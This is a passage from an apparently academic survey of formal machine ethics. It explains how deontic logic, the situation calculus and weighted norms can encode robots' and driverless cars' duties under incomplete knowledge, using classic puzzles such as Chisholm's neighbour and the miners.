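The lenient rule always lets the robot release the gas without checking, because the floor might be empty. If injury is the only harm that counts, the robot can even keep an option permissible by not looking, like the car that had to obey only the duties it knew of. The cautious rule never permits releasing the gas without looking. When injury and damage count equally, it permits no plan at all, because S0 is a dilemma even for a robot with full information. Ranking injury above damage solves this. The first step rules out the gas, and the second rules out evacuating without looking, because that causes avoidable damage if nobody is there, which leaves looking first as the only permissible plan.

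Neither rule depends on how likely each K-alternative is. The cautious rule forbids the gas if there is even a remote possibility that someone is hidden from the camera, and the lenient rule permits it if there is even a remote possibility that the floor is empty.

The cautious rule still satisfies Arrow. Suppose it permits a plan in Π and that plan remains in a smaller set. Harm Avoidance then permits the plan in every K-alternative, so Harm Avoidance's verdicts on the remaining plans do not change in any K-alternative.

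The lenient rule does not satisfy Arrow. Suppose a worker is in either the east room or the west room, and the robot can flood the east room, the west room or both. The lenient rule permits flooding either room alone, since the worker might be in the other one. It forbids flooding both, which causes an avoidable injury wherever the worker is. Now suppose the robot can no longer flood the west room alone. If the worker is in the east room, flooding that room and flooding both rooms would each injure them, so the injury is unavoidable in that K-alternative. The lenient rule now permits flooding both rooms because, although the robot knows that this will injure the worker, it does not know that the injury is avoidable.

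## Writing duties into a theory of action

The agent designed by Pagnucco and colleagues discards plans that break a known duty, so it needs duties in a form that a program can check. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, provides one. Its most studied version, standard deontic logic, defines all three in terms of ideal worlds, where everyone does what they ought to do:

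- Oφ, "φ is obligatory", means that φ is true in every ideal world.
- Pφ, "φ is permitted", means that φ is true in at least one ideal world. It is short for ¬O¬φ.
- Fφ, "φ is forbidden", means that φ is true in no ideal world. It is short for ¬Pφ.

Obligation is defined much like knowledge, with ideal worlds in place of K-alternatives. The actual situation is always a K-alternative, but the actual world need not be ideal, because people break their duties. The logic requires only that at least one ideal world exists, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

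Whatever follows logically from an obligatory statement is also obligatory, which has odd results. For example, if you post a letter, it is true that you post it or burn it. So if you ought to post the letter, you also ought to post it or burn it, which sounds as if burning it would fulfil the duty.

A more serious problem is that standard deontic logic cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken. In Claßen and Delgrande's example, a household robot should not touch an antique vase, but if it has to move the vase, it should do so gently. A robot needs such rules when every available plan breaks some duty.

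### Gentle murder and the neighbour

A puzzle that J. W. Forrester published in 1984 has three statements:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. He does murder Jones.

Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The statements become O¬m, m → Og and m. The last two imply Og. Murdering gently is murdering, so g implies m, and Om follows. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones and ought not to, which is a contradiction in this logic, although the English statements are consistent.

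Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, has four:

1. You ought to help your neighbour.
2. If you help, you ought to tell them you are coming.
3. If you don't help, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
4. You don't help.

One translation, with h for helping and t for telling, is Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. The first two formulas imply Ot, because you help in every ideal world and therefore also tell, and the last two imply O¬t.

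This translation puts the O in different places in statements 2 and 3, although the English sentences have the same form. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If statement 2 becomes h → Ot, it follows from statement 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If statement 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from statement 1, because you help in every ideal world.

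Logicians concluded that a conditional duty needs a two-place operator, such as O(tell/help), which means "telling is obligatory given that you help". To interpret it, we have to order worlds from better to worse. If we only divide worlds into ideal and non-ideal, we cannot determine whether someone who is not going to help would do worse by telling the neighbour or by saying nothing.

### Obligations as fluents

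One way to add duties to the situation calculus is to treat an obligation as a fluent, which actions can make true or false. Demolombe and Herzig (2004), in *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, start from the frame problem for duties, which is how to determine which obligations remain after an action. They restrict obligations to simple statements and apply Reiter's assumption to duties by assuming that the designer has listed every action and circumstance that can change an obligation.

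Suppose that the care robot must lock any door it has unlocked. A fluent MustLock could have this axiom:

MustLock(do(a, s)) ≡ a = unlock ∨ (MustLock(s) ∧ a ≠ lock)

The robot acquires the duty by unlocking the door, keeps it while it knocks or opens the door, and loses it by locking the door.

In *The Chisholm paradox and the situation calculus*, Pozos-Parra and Demolombe formalise Chisholm's statements using obligation fluents with successor state axioms. A fluent like MustLock has no internal structure, so no further duties follow from it automatically. This blocks the inference from a duty to murder gently to a duty to murder. But MustLock and a separate fluent MustNotLock can both be true, so the designer has to rule out such conflicts by hand.

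Demolombe also worked with a richer representation in which, as Kalala and colleagues describe it, each situation has a set of deontic alternatives ranked by how ideal they are. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the alternatives at the highest level. In Chisholm's example, telling and then helping would be at the top, doing neither would be lower, and telling without helping would be lower still. This ranking contains the information that the puzzle requires, but obligation is defined using only the top level, so the definition doesn't establish what someone who is not going to help should do.

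Demolombe and Pozos Parra (2009), in *Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus*, do not rank alternatives. They distinguish two reasons why a bus driver might stop at a junction. If there is a traffic jam, the bus cannot advance, because two vehicles cannot be in the same place. If the light is red, the bus could advance but should not. They write the second reason as a rule about an ideal fact:

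TrafficLight(x, red, s) → O¬Position(x, s)

This rule states the duty but does not make a robot follow it. An added rule about the robot's beliefs makes it obedient. If the robot believes that it is at x and that the light at x + 1 is red, it believes that it will still be at x after its next action. A planner that uses this rule to predict the robot's position will not plan to cross on red.

The rule applies whatever the next action is. If the robot advances anyway, the ordinary axiom for its beliefs puts it at x + 1 while the added rule keeps it at x, so it believes that it is in both places. The rule can therefore guide a robot that obeys it but can't describe what happens when the robot disobeys, so a contrary-to-duty obligation has to cover that case.

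### Duties as a relation between situations

Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking and model duty on Scherl and Levesque's account of knowledge. They replace K with a relation O, where O(s′, s) means that s′ is a deontic alternative to s:

Oblg(φ, s) means ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

They study contracts that programs carry out, in which a party can acquire a duty by acting. In their main example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires a duty to have it locked.

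The deontic relation O cannot be reflexive like the knowledge relation K, because then every duty would already be fulfilled. Kalala and colleagues instead require seriality, so that every situation has at least one deontic alternative, and secondary reflexivity, so that each alternative is an alternative to itself. Whatever is obligatory in an alternative is therefore also true there.

The successor state axiom for O treats three kinds of action differently. Below, F is a fluent that some action can make obligatory.

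- An ordinary action, such as walking to the door, neither creates nor ends a duty. The new alternatives are the results of doing the same action in each old alternative, as in the axiom for K when the agent senses nothing.
- An obligation-producing action, such as unlocking the door, makes F obligatory. The new alternatives are the results of doing any action in an old alternative, provided that F is true afterwards. After the robot unlocks the door, for example, one alternative might be a situation in which it has just locked it.
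- An obligation-releasing action makes an obligatory F true in the actual world, which is supposed to end the duty. The new alternatives are the results of doing the same action in each old alternative, but the axiom keeps only those in which F is false.

The last condition is there because F is obligatory if it is true in every alternative, so the duty can end only if F is false in at least one.

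Kalala and colleagues state a correctness theorem: an obligation-producing action creates its duty, the duty stops when F becomes true, and it persists as long as F remains false. To make a duty persist, the axiom keeps only alternatives in which F is still true.

### Does locking the door end the duty?

We can test this on the care robot's door. Suppose that unlocking the door creates a duty to have it locked, and locking it creates no new duty. As in Kalala and colleagues' domain, pressing a button also opens and unlocks the door, without creating a duty. We ignore the preconditions of actions to keep the example simple.

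After the robot unlocks the door, the actual door is unlocked, but the door is locked in every deontic alternative. The robot then does one more action:

| Next action | Actual door afterwards | Door in each alternative afterwards | The axiom keeps alternatives where the door is | Alternatives left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knock | unlocked | locked | locked | all |
| lock | locked | locked | unlocked | none |
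| press the button | unlocked | unlocked | locked | none |

The duty persists when the robot knocks, as intended. When the robot locks the door, the axiom is meant to end the duty by keeping only the alternatives in which the door is unlocked afterward. But no alternatives remain, because the successor state axiom for Locked makes the door locked after that action in every situation.

Pressing the button also empties the set. The robot has still not locked the door, so the duty should persist. The axiom therefore selects alternatives in which the door is locked, but pressing the button has unlocked it in all of them.

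By the definition of Oblg, every statement is obligatory when there are no alternatives. The robot would then have a duty to have the door locked and a duty to have it unlocked. This contradicts the part of the theorem about stopping duties, which implies that Locked is no longer obligatory. The proof assumes that there is an alternative after the releasing action and shows that F is false there, but there is none. An empty set of alternatives also contradicts a second theorem, that seriality carries over from the initial situations to all executable ones. The proof of that theorem omits a check that the axiom's extra conditions can be met.

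In Kalala and colleagues' full example, locking the door also creates a duty to notify the manager, so the axiom treats it as an obligation-producing action. Notifying the manager only releases a duty, and the axiom fails for it in the same way. The manager has been notified in every resulting alternative, but the axiom keeps only alternatives where the manager has not been notified.

The axiom as printed differs from the version that the proofs use. Its final clause has the form "if the action produces a duty, then ...", which is automatically true for every action that produces none. Under a literal reading, the result of doing any action in any old alternative is therefore a new alternative. The set of new alternatives is then not empty, and locking the door does end the duty. But knocking also ends it, because one of the new alternatives is the result of pressing the button, so the part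 of the theorem about persistence fails instead.

The difficulty comes from modelling duty on knowledge. Learning only removes alternatives, so the axiom for K never has to restore any, but ending a duty requires restoring alternatives that the duty had excluded. A repaired axiom could keep the situations that result from locking the door and add, for each one, a situation that differs only in that the door is unlocked. This would end the duty to have the door locked and leave the robot's other duties unchanged. The fluent MustLock avoids this problem because it records the duty directly.

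Another question is which duties should end when fulfilled. A duty to lock a door ends once the door is locked, but a duty to keep it locked all night continues. In *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2025) distinguish several types of obligation by letting an action's preconditions and effects depend on earlier situations as well as the current one.

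If the axiom were repaired, obligation would still mean truth in every alternative, so both puzzles would return. If gentle murder is obligatory, so is murder, and seriality makes this inconsistent with a duty not to murder. Kalala and colleagues leave contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, where they plan to add predicates that record violations.

### Duties about actions

Claßen and Delgrande attach duties to actions instead of states. They describe actions in Golog, a programming language defined on top of the situation calculus, which researchers have used to control mobile robots. A Golog program combines simple actions into complex ones:

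- φ? tests whether φ is true, and the program can continue only if it is.
- δ₁; δ₂ does δ₁ and then δ₂.
- δ₁ + δ₂ does either δ₁ or δ₂.
- πv.δ chooses a value for v and does δ with it.

Do(δ, s, s′) means the agent can start program δ in situation s and finish in s′. The conditional "if φ then δ₁ else δ₂", like the one in the car's program for looking before it swerves, is shorthand for (φ?; δ₁) + (¬φ?; δ₂).

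Claßen and Delgrande add three things to this language. The first is action aspects, which describe how the agent does something. For example, close(door; {gently}) is a more specific version of close(door; {}), which covers every way of closing the door. Most planners can ignore aspects because the door ends up shut either way, but slamming it is worse in a library than in a noisy factory.

They also add joint actions. The program δ₁ × δ₂ allows only what both δ₁ and δ₂ allow, so (walk + sing) × (sing + talk) allows only singing. The × operator does not mean doing two things at once.

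The last addition is negation. Claßen and Delgrande define ¬δ as doing a single action that δ does not allow. If ¬δ instead led to every situation that δ does not lead to, not eating a pizza could take the agent back to the initial situation, as if it had travelled back in time. They apply negation only to programs that are one action long. For longer programs, it is unclear what negation should mean. Someone who refrains from telling and then helping might do neither, or might tell the neighbour and then stay at home.

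### Ranking what the agent could do

A duty is a rule of the form δ ⇒ γ, which means "if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ". The duty ⊤ ⇒ γ, where ⊤ stands for any single action, is unconditional. To comply with δ ⇒ γ, the agent has to do ¬δ + γ, that is, either avoid δ or do γ.

The rules determine a ranking of the agent's actions, in which 0 is best:

1. Let R₀ be the set of all the rules.
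2. Call a rule exceptional if the agent cannot do what its "if" part describes while complying with every rule in the set.
3. Let R₁ contain the exceptional rules in R₀, let R₂ contain those that are still exceptional within R₁, and so on.
4. The rank of an action is the smallest i for which the action complies with every rule in Rᵢ.

Forrester's puzzle has two rules, "do not murder Jones" and "if you murder Jones, do so gently". No murder complies with both, so the second rule is exceptional and is the only rule in R₁. A gentle murder complies with the second rule, so R₂ is empty.

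| Smith's action | Complies with R₀? | Complies with R₁? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything except murder | yes | yes | 0 |
| gentle murder | no | yes | 1 |
| any other murder | no | no | 2 |

A program γ is obligatory given δ if γ allows exactly the best-ranked ways of doing δ. It is therefore obligatory not to murder, but given that Smith murders, it is obligatory that he murder gently. A gentle murder is still a murder, but this doesn't create an unconditional duty to murder, because the duty to murder gently applies only if Smith murders.

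This definition also solves the problem about the letter. If posting it is the single best action, "post or burn" is not obligatory, because it allows a worse action. Similarly, γ is permitted given δ if everything γ allows is among the best ways of doing δ. Permission to do a or b therefore implies permission to do a and permission to do b, which is not a theorem of standard deontic logic.

Requiring γ to allow all the best actions, and only those, excludes some duties we would expect the agent to have. For example, under this definition, an agent that ought to post the letter has no duty not to burn it, because "not burning the letter" also allows knocking on a door, which is not one of the best actions.

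Philosophers distinguish prima facie duties, which are general principles that can conflict, from all-things-considered duties, which are what the agent should do after taking everything into account. In this system, the designer writes the prima facie duties as rules, and the all-things-considered duties follow from the ranking. Claßen and Delgrande illustrate this with two rules: when you eat, you should not use your hands, but when you eat pizza, you should. The second rule is exceptional, so the more specific rule prevails, and eating pizza with your hands ranks above eating it without them.

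The same example reveals two problems. First, eating pizza with your hands has rank 1 and not eating at all has rank 0, so the system implies that you ought not to eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this and explain that they borrowed the ranking method from reasoning about what is normal. The method ranks exceptions as less ideal, and eating pizza with your hands is an exception to the usual way of eating. Second, they list eating a steak with your hands as rank 2, but their definitions give it rank 1 because it complies with the only rule in R₁. That is the same rank as eating pizza with your hands, even though only the steak eater has bad manners.

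A rank also does not measure how many duties an action breaks. Suppose the rules are to eat without your hands and to eat quietly. Neither is exceptional, because you can comply with both while eating, so R₁ is empty. Every way of eating that breaks at least one rule has rank 1, so if you eat with your hands, eating quietly ranks no better than eating noisily.

### Telling the neighbour first

Chisholm's puzzle concerns two actions in order, so Claßen and Delgrande use rules about what to do immediately before or after another action:

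- After any action, help.
- If you are going to help, tell the neighbour immediately before.
- If you are not going to help, do not tell the neighbour immediately before.

The agent can comply with all three only by telling and then helping. This makes the third rule exceptional, because its "if" part requires not helping. R₁ contains only that rule, and R₂ is empty. Pairs of actions then have these ranks:

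| First action | Second action | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell | help | none | 0 |
| something else | help | tell before helping | 1 |
| something else | something else | help | 1 |
| tell | something else | help; don't tell if not helping | 2 |

The three rules have the same form, none makes another redundant, and there is no contradiction. If the agent is not going to help, it is better not to tell the neighbour, as the third of Chisholm's statements requires. But turning up unannounced to help ranks the same as not helping at all, although most neighbours would prefer the help. The designer cannot say that one duty matters more than the other.

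Since the rules apply only to consecutive actions, an agent that tells the neighbour, buys supplies and then helps counts as having told without helping. Claßen and Delgrande address this in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* by changing the rule to "help within k actions", counting the current one. With k = 3, the agent can tell the neighbour, buy supplies and then help without breaking any rule at the first step. With k = 2, the results are the same as in the table.

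They compare this with an approach by Meyer and others, in which an action is forbidden if it leads to a state marked as a violation. Chisholm's puzzle then needs a separate marker for each duty. The designer has to say which combinations of violations are worse, and the number of combinations doubles with each added marker. Deriving the ranking from the rules avoids this work, but the designer can then no longer decide how serious each violation is.

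### Turning the rules into ordinary axioms

An agent usually has a longer task to complete, so Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks over the whole sequence of actions. They then translate the result into a basic action theory, so that an existing planner can use it without a separate program for reasoning about duties. This takes a numerical fluent, ideal, for which lower values are better:

ideal(S0) = 0

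ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

The function bad(a, s) gives the rank of doing action a in situation s. In Forrester's example, the rank is 0 for anything except murder, 1 for a gentle murder and 2 for any other murder. The planner searches for a plan that achieves its goal with the lowest value of ideal. Claßen and Delgrande prove that the translation gives the same totals as the original ranking.

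No later action reduces the total, so an agent cannot make up for a bad deed. Adding ranks treats them as amounts, although they started as positions in an order. If Forrester's rules covered every possible victim, the sum would make two gentle murders exactly as bad as one brutal murder. That equivalence is not in the rules, and Claßen and Delgrande present the sum as only one option.

For rules about consecutive actions, the theory also has to remember the previous action. A fluent DidTell is true if the last action was telling the neighbour. In Chisholm's example, bad(a, s) has three possible values:

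- 0 if DidTell(s) is true and a is help
- 1 if DidTell(s) is false
- 2 if DidTell(s) is true and a is anything else

The plan [tell, help] then totals 1, because DidTell is false at the start and the first action always adds 1. The plans [wait, help] and [wait, wait] each total 2, and [tell, wait] totals 3, so the order is the same as before.

Longer plans give a strange result. The total is 3 if the agent tells, helps and then waits twice, but only 2 if it tells, helps and then does both again. The agent should therefore keep announcing its visits and helping for ever, even if the neighbour needed help only once, because the rule "after any action, help" never expires.

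The designer could make the rule apply only while a fluent NeedsHelp is true. But the translation assumes that an action has the same rank in every situation, and Claßen and Delgrande guarantee this only for rules that mention no fluents, so the guarantee would not cover this rule.

### States, actions and missing facts

Whether to write a duty about states or actions depends partly on what it requires. A duty to keep a fire door shut at night concerns a state, because it does not matter how the robot shuts the door, and a rule about actions would have to cover every action that could leave it open. A duty to close a library door gently concerns an action, because slamming the door would leave it in the same state. To write this duty in terms of states, the designer would need to add a fluent that records the slam.

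The approaches also differ in what they imply for an agent that does not know all the facts. Kalala and colleagues' theory has no K, so a duty applies whether or not the agent is aware of it. If we add K, the robot knows about duties that its own actions always create. It knows that it has unlocked the door, and unlocking creates the duty in every K-alternative. But it may be unaware of a duty that depends on a fact in the world, as the car was before it looked at the side road.

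Demolombe and Pozos Parra make obedience depend on what the robot believes, so it may break a duty when it does not know its position or the colour of the light. They suggest adding a rule that a robot which discovers it is on a crossing with a red light should move on and clear the junction. This is in effect a contrary-to-duty obligation, although they write it as another rule about what the robot believes will happen next.

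Claßen and Delgrande set ignorance aside. Their method counts a rule as exceptional only if the theory can prove that it is, and they require the theory to settle this question for every rule. An example with the driverless car shows why. Suppose that the car has two rules:

- If the side road is occupied, do not swerve.
- If you swerve, sound the horn.

If the car's theory entails that the road is occupied, swerving always breaks the first rule, so the second rule is exceptional. Going straight has rank 0, swerving with the horn has rank 1 and swerving silently has rank 2. If the theory leaves open whether the road is occupied, it does not entail that the second rule is exceptional, because the car could comply with both rules by sounding its horn and swerving into an empty road. R₁ is then empty, and swerving has rank 1 with or without the horn, so the car would have no reason to sound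 its horn when it does not know whether the road is occupied.

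## Duties that depend on belief, and duties about knowledge

If there are people in the side road but the car has not looked left, we could say that it ought to keep out because they are there, or that it has no duty to keep out until it learns about them. Philosophers use "the objective ought" for what is best given the facts, and "the subjective ought" for what is best given the agent's information.

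A well-known puzzle, used as a test case in *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), shows how much the two can differ. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. The table gives the number of miners they would save.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
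|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft that the miners are in. But most people would say that they ought to block neither, even though they know this is not the best action given the facts. The subjective ought is therefore not just the agent's best guess at the objective one. Cignarale's logic reaches this intuitive answer by averaging over the possibilities, which gives 9 for blocking neither shaft and 5 for blocking either one. Wald's and Savage's rules give the same answer.

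### A doctor who has not been told

In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan make duties depend on what the agent knows. In their main example, a doctor called Uma has a neighbour, Sam, who is ill. Uma has no duty to treat Sam while she doesn't know he is ill, but she acquires one when his daughter Ann tells her. Because Uma's duty depends on her being told, Ann has a duty to tell her.

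Pacuit and colleagues, like Reiter, describe the world by its history, but in their model each agent sees only some of the events. An agent's local history contains the events it saw, with a tick of the clock in place of each one it missed. The agent knows whatever is true in every possible history that would look the same to it. Uma has not seen Sam vomit, so she does not know that he is ill. When Ann says that he is vomiting, Uma learns that this is true, but only because the designer has left out every history in which Ann says it falsely. If Ann might be lying, Uma learns nothing about Sam from her words.

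New information can also end a duty. Suppose Uma is about to give a patient the best drug for his condition, and a nurse, Rebecca, knows he is allergic to it. Rebecca ought to tell Uma, who then ought to use another drug. Pacuit and colleagues use the term "default obligation" for a duty that holds as far as the agent knows but that better information can override. Grossi and colleagues (2021) add an operator for changes of duty caused by new information or by a change in the facts.

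Ignorance does not always remove a duty. A hospital has a duty to be aware of a patient's condition at all times, so if she has a heart attack, it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed. This duty cannot depend on the hospital already knowing about the heart attack.

When duties depend on what each individual knows, a group can also have a duty that none of its members has individually. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, which, as newspapers told it, 38 neighbours watched without acting. They conclude that the neighbours had a duty as a group, but none had even a default obligation individually. Someone designing a system of several hospital robots would have to prevent this, for example by giving each robot a duty to check whether another has already called for help.

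### Bets on a hidden coin

Three puzzles by the philosopher John Horty show why simply adding a knowledge operator to an objective theory of duty does not work. They use stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which an agent acts by narrowing down the ways the future could go. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ results from all of its optimal actions, meaning those that no other available action beats.

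In each puzzle, someone has hidden a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. Only the payment for declining varies:

- If declining pays €5, the correct bet is the only optimal action, whichever way the coin lies. The agent therefore knows that it ought to bet, although it could lose €5 by doing so.
- If declining pays €10, it ties with the correct bet. Since one of the optimal actions is a bet, the agent has no duty to decline, although declining is the only way to be sure of the €10.
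- If declining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win, but it has no way of knowingly doing so.

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) adds types of action to the logic, so that betting on heads is the same type of action whichever side of the coin is up. Horty's theory of epistemic oughts (2019) uses these types to solve the puzzles. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) replies that the types are unnecessary. A fuller version, *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019), objects that they make the logic harder to axiomatise.

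Their own solution uses two operators. The objective ought is unchanged. For the subjective ought, one action beats another if it is at least as good in every case the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and the reverse is not true. If declining pays €5, no action beats any other, so the agent has no subjective duty to bet. If declining pays €10, it beats both bets, so the agent ought to decline.

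In the last puzzle, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three actions as unbeaten, but by their definition betting on heads beats declining, because it pays €10 if the coin shows heads and the same as declining if it shows tails. The agent therefore ought to bet, which is reasonable when betting is free. They are still right that the agent has no subjective duty to win, since either bet could lose.

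The situation calculus already has types of action, since swerve is the same action in every K-alternative even though do(swerve, S0) and do(swerve, S1) are different situations. A designer can therefore define subjective duties by comparing plans across K-alternatives. But this comparison is often inconclusive. In the miners' puzzle, none of the three actions does better than another in every K-alternative, so the rescuers would have no subjective duty to leave both shafts open. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses probabilities instead, which can settle such cases.

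### Norms that mention beliefs

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) starts from a list of norms instead of the values of outcomes. "Doxastic" means concerning belief. O(ω/φ) means that ω is obligatory if φ is true, and F(ω/φ) means that ω is forbidden if φ is true.

The designer has to write each conditional norm explicitly, because φ → Oω would be true whenever φ was false, as in Chisholm's puzzle.

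A norm's content must be a single simple statement, such as "the car moves right", or another norm. For example, a designer can write that if drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden too. The content cannot contain "and" or "or", so a duty to post a letter does not imply a duty to post it or burn it. Engesser and Ciabattoni took this restriction partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy in which each command has a single goal. Their logic also lets an action be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

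The conditions are less restricted and can include beliefs. Bφ means that the agent believes φ, and ¬B¬φ means that it cannot rule φ out. Beliefs are consistent but can be false, and the agent always knows what it believes.

In their example, a car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but there may be a cyclist on its right. The designer could forbid moving right if the car believes that a cyclist is there, or if it cannot rule one out:

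| The car's belief | F(right/B cyclist) | F(right/¬B¬cyclist) |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is there | forbidden | forbidden |
| Undecided | not forbidden | forbidden |
| No cyclist is there | not forbidden | not forbidden |

The two norms differ only when the car is undecided about whether a cyclist is there. If it wrongly believes that no cyclist is there, neither norm stops it from moving right.

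The car also needs to believe that the norm exists. If it cannot rule out a cyclist and is unaware of the norm in the last column, moving right is forbidden, but the car does not believe so. The logic can therefore distinguish ignorance of the facts from ignorance of the rules.

### The emergency vehicle and the cyclist

To choose between decisions, Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and add up the weights of the norms that each decision violates. The objective total uses the actual facts. The subjective total uses the worst case compatible with the agent's beliefs, so their method applies Wald's rule to violations. They consider the best case unrealistic, and they reject the average because the possibilities may not be equally likely.

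Suppose the car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching, but is undecided about the cyclist. It has two norms, this time about the facts:

- O(right/emergency), with weight 1
- F(right/cyclist), with weight 2

| Decision | Objective total, cyclist present | Objective total, no cyclist | Subjective total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

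The subjectively best decision is not to move right. This is also objectively best if there is a cyclist. If there is no cyclist, moving right is objectively best, with a cost of 0, and the car delays the emergency vehicle unnecessarily by not doing so.

The subjective choice would be the same if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million. By contrast, an agent that minimised the expected total would move right whenever the probability was below 1/2. The choice also depends on the weights. If making way had a weight of 3, the undecided car would move right, even though it might hit someone.

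The weights also handle duties that apply when another duty is broken. In Forrester's puzzle, a brutal murder violates both the norm against murder and the norm to murder gently, so it counts as worse than a gentle one whatever the weights. This approach solves a problem with Claßen and Delgrande's ranking, which gave a swerving car no reason to sound its horn when it lacked information about whether the side road was occupied. With weighted norms, sounding the horn reduces the number of rules violated in the worst case from two to one.

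### When the two totals agree

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjective and objective totals are equal for every decision if the problem meets two conditions (and every decision the agent can choose is consistent with the facts and norms):

- Locality: the conditions of the norms mention only the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a belief about whether each norm exists and whether its content is true, unless these are up to the agent.
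- Truthfulness: the agent has no false beliefs about anything outside its control.

The cyclist example is truthful, because the car is undecided rather than wrong. It is not local, because the norms are about whether an emergency vehicle and a cyclist are actually there. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore rewrite the norms, now with a weight of 1 each:

- Move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
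- Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

Suppose that no cyclist is there but the car does not know this. Under the revised norms, moving right has a penalty of 1 and not moving right has a penalty of 0, both subjectively and objectively. But the emergency vehicle still has to wait, as it did under the original norms. The subjective and objective totals agree only because the delay no longer violates any norm.

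The rewritten norms also do not cover a more serious mistake. Suppose the car believes there is no cyclist when there is one. Moving right violates neither norm, so even the objective total is 0 when the car hits the cyclist. The example is not truthful, but the totals still agree because in a local problem they can differ only if the agent is wrong about which norms exist or whether their content is true. Agreement between the totals is therefore not evidence that the car is safe. To evaluate the car after an accident, a designer needs to keep the norms about the facts as well.

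Locality has a computational benefit. A program can translate a local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver chooses true or false for each variable. The solver must satisfy all the hard constraints and minimise the total weight of the soft constraints it leaves unsatisfied. The translation has three steps:

1. Use one variable for each thing the agent decides, and replace each belief about anything else with true or false.
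2. Add a variable for each norm, with a hard constraint that makes it true exactly when the decision violates the norm.
3. Add a soft constraint that this variable is false, with the norm's weight.

In the rewritten example, the undecided car cannot violate the norm to move right, because that norm's condition is false. It violates the other norm exactly when the variable for moving right is true. The solver therefore makes that variable false, which gives a penalty of 0. The translation takes polynomial time, but solving the result can still be hard. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, and they leave non-local problems to future work.

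### Duties to know

So far, beliefs have determined which duties apply. Other duties are themselves about what someone knows. Engesser and Ciabattoni exclude these, because a norm's content cannot be a belief, but a designer can often replace such a duty with one about an action:

| Duty | Whose knowledge or belief it concerns | Does the agent need beliefs about others' beliefs? | In Engesser and Ciabattoni's language |
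|---|---|---|---|
| Find out before acting | the agent's | no | only as a duty to look |
| Tell someone what they need to know | the other person's | yes, to judge whether they already know | only as a duty to speak |
| Do not lie | the agent's | no | yes |
| Do not deceive | the other person's | yes | only as a ban on particular acts |
| Keep information private | other people's | yes, to predict what they could work out | only as a ban on particular disclosures |
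| Decide without a protected attribute | the agent's | no | only as a ban on looking it up |

In the situation calculus, we can combine Knows with the operator Oblg and write duties to know directly. This needs some care. Suppose the hospital has a duty to know that its patient is having a heart attack:

Oblg(Knows(HeartAttack), s)

Knowledge is always true, so the patient is having a heart attack in every deontic alternative. It follows that she ought to be having one. This is Åqvist's paradox, named after the logician Lennart Åqvist. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, avoid it by using "knowing whether", an earlier solution by Hulstijn. The hospital's duty becomes

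Oblg(Knows(HeartAttack) ∨ Knows(¬HeartAttack), s)

This does not imply that the patient ought to be ill, because the hospital could also fulfil the duty by knowing that she is well.

A duty to look before swerving can take the same form, with Clear in place of HeartAttack. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language can instead make looking obligatory whenever the car is undecided. The axiom for K can be used to derive what the car would learn by looking, but their method cannot, because it fixes the car's beliefs before the car chooses.

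### Telling a colleague about an allergy

Cignarale combines duties with a logic of how actions change knowledge. Only actions can be obligatory, but a formula can also include an action's result, such as someone knowing something. For example, a formula can express that Bethany ought to tell Alice about an allergy, with the result that Alice knows about it.

This comes from a version of the story about Uma and Rebecca. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The usual drug works almost 100% of the time, but never for patients with a certain allergy, while the alternative works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice thinks the patient is as likely as not to have the allergy. The usual drug therefore has an expected value of 50 and the alternative 40, so she ought to give the usual drug. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy and that Alice does not know this. If Alice knew, the expected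 value would be 0 for the usual drug and 40 for the alternative, and she ought to give the alternative.

Cignarale's definitions do not make telling Alice better than silence, although the natural conclusion is that Bethany ought to tell her. The value of an action is the average over the situations that Bethany considers possible afterwards. Whether or not she tells Alice, there are two such situations: Alice gives the usual drug, worth 0, or the alternative, worth 40. Both actions therefore have a value of 20, and since ties count as best, Bethany also ought to say nothing. The two actions differ only in whether they achieve the required result, that Alice knows. For telling to have the higher value, Bethany would have to predict that Alice will do what seems best to her. Silence would then be worth 0 and telling 40.

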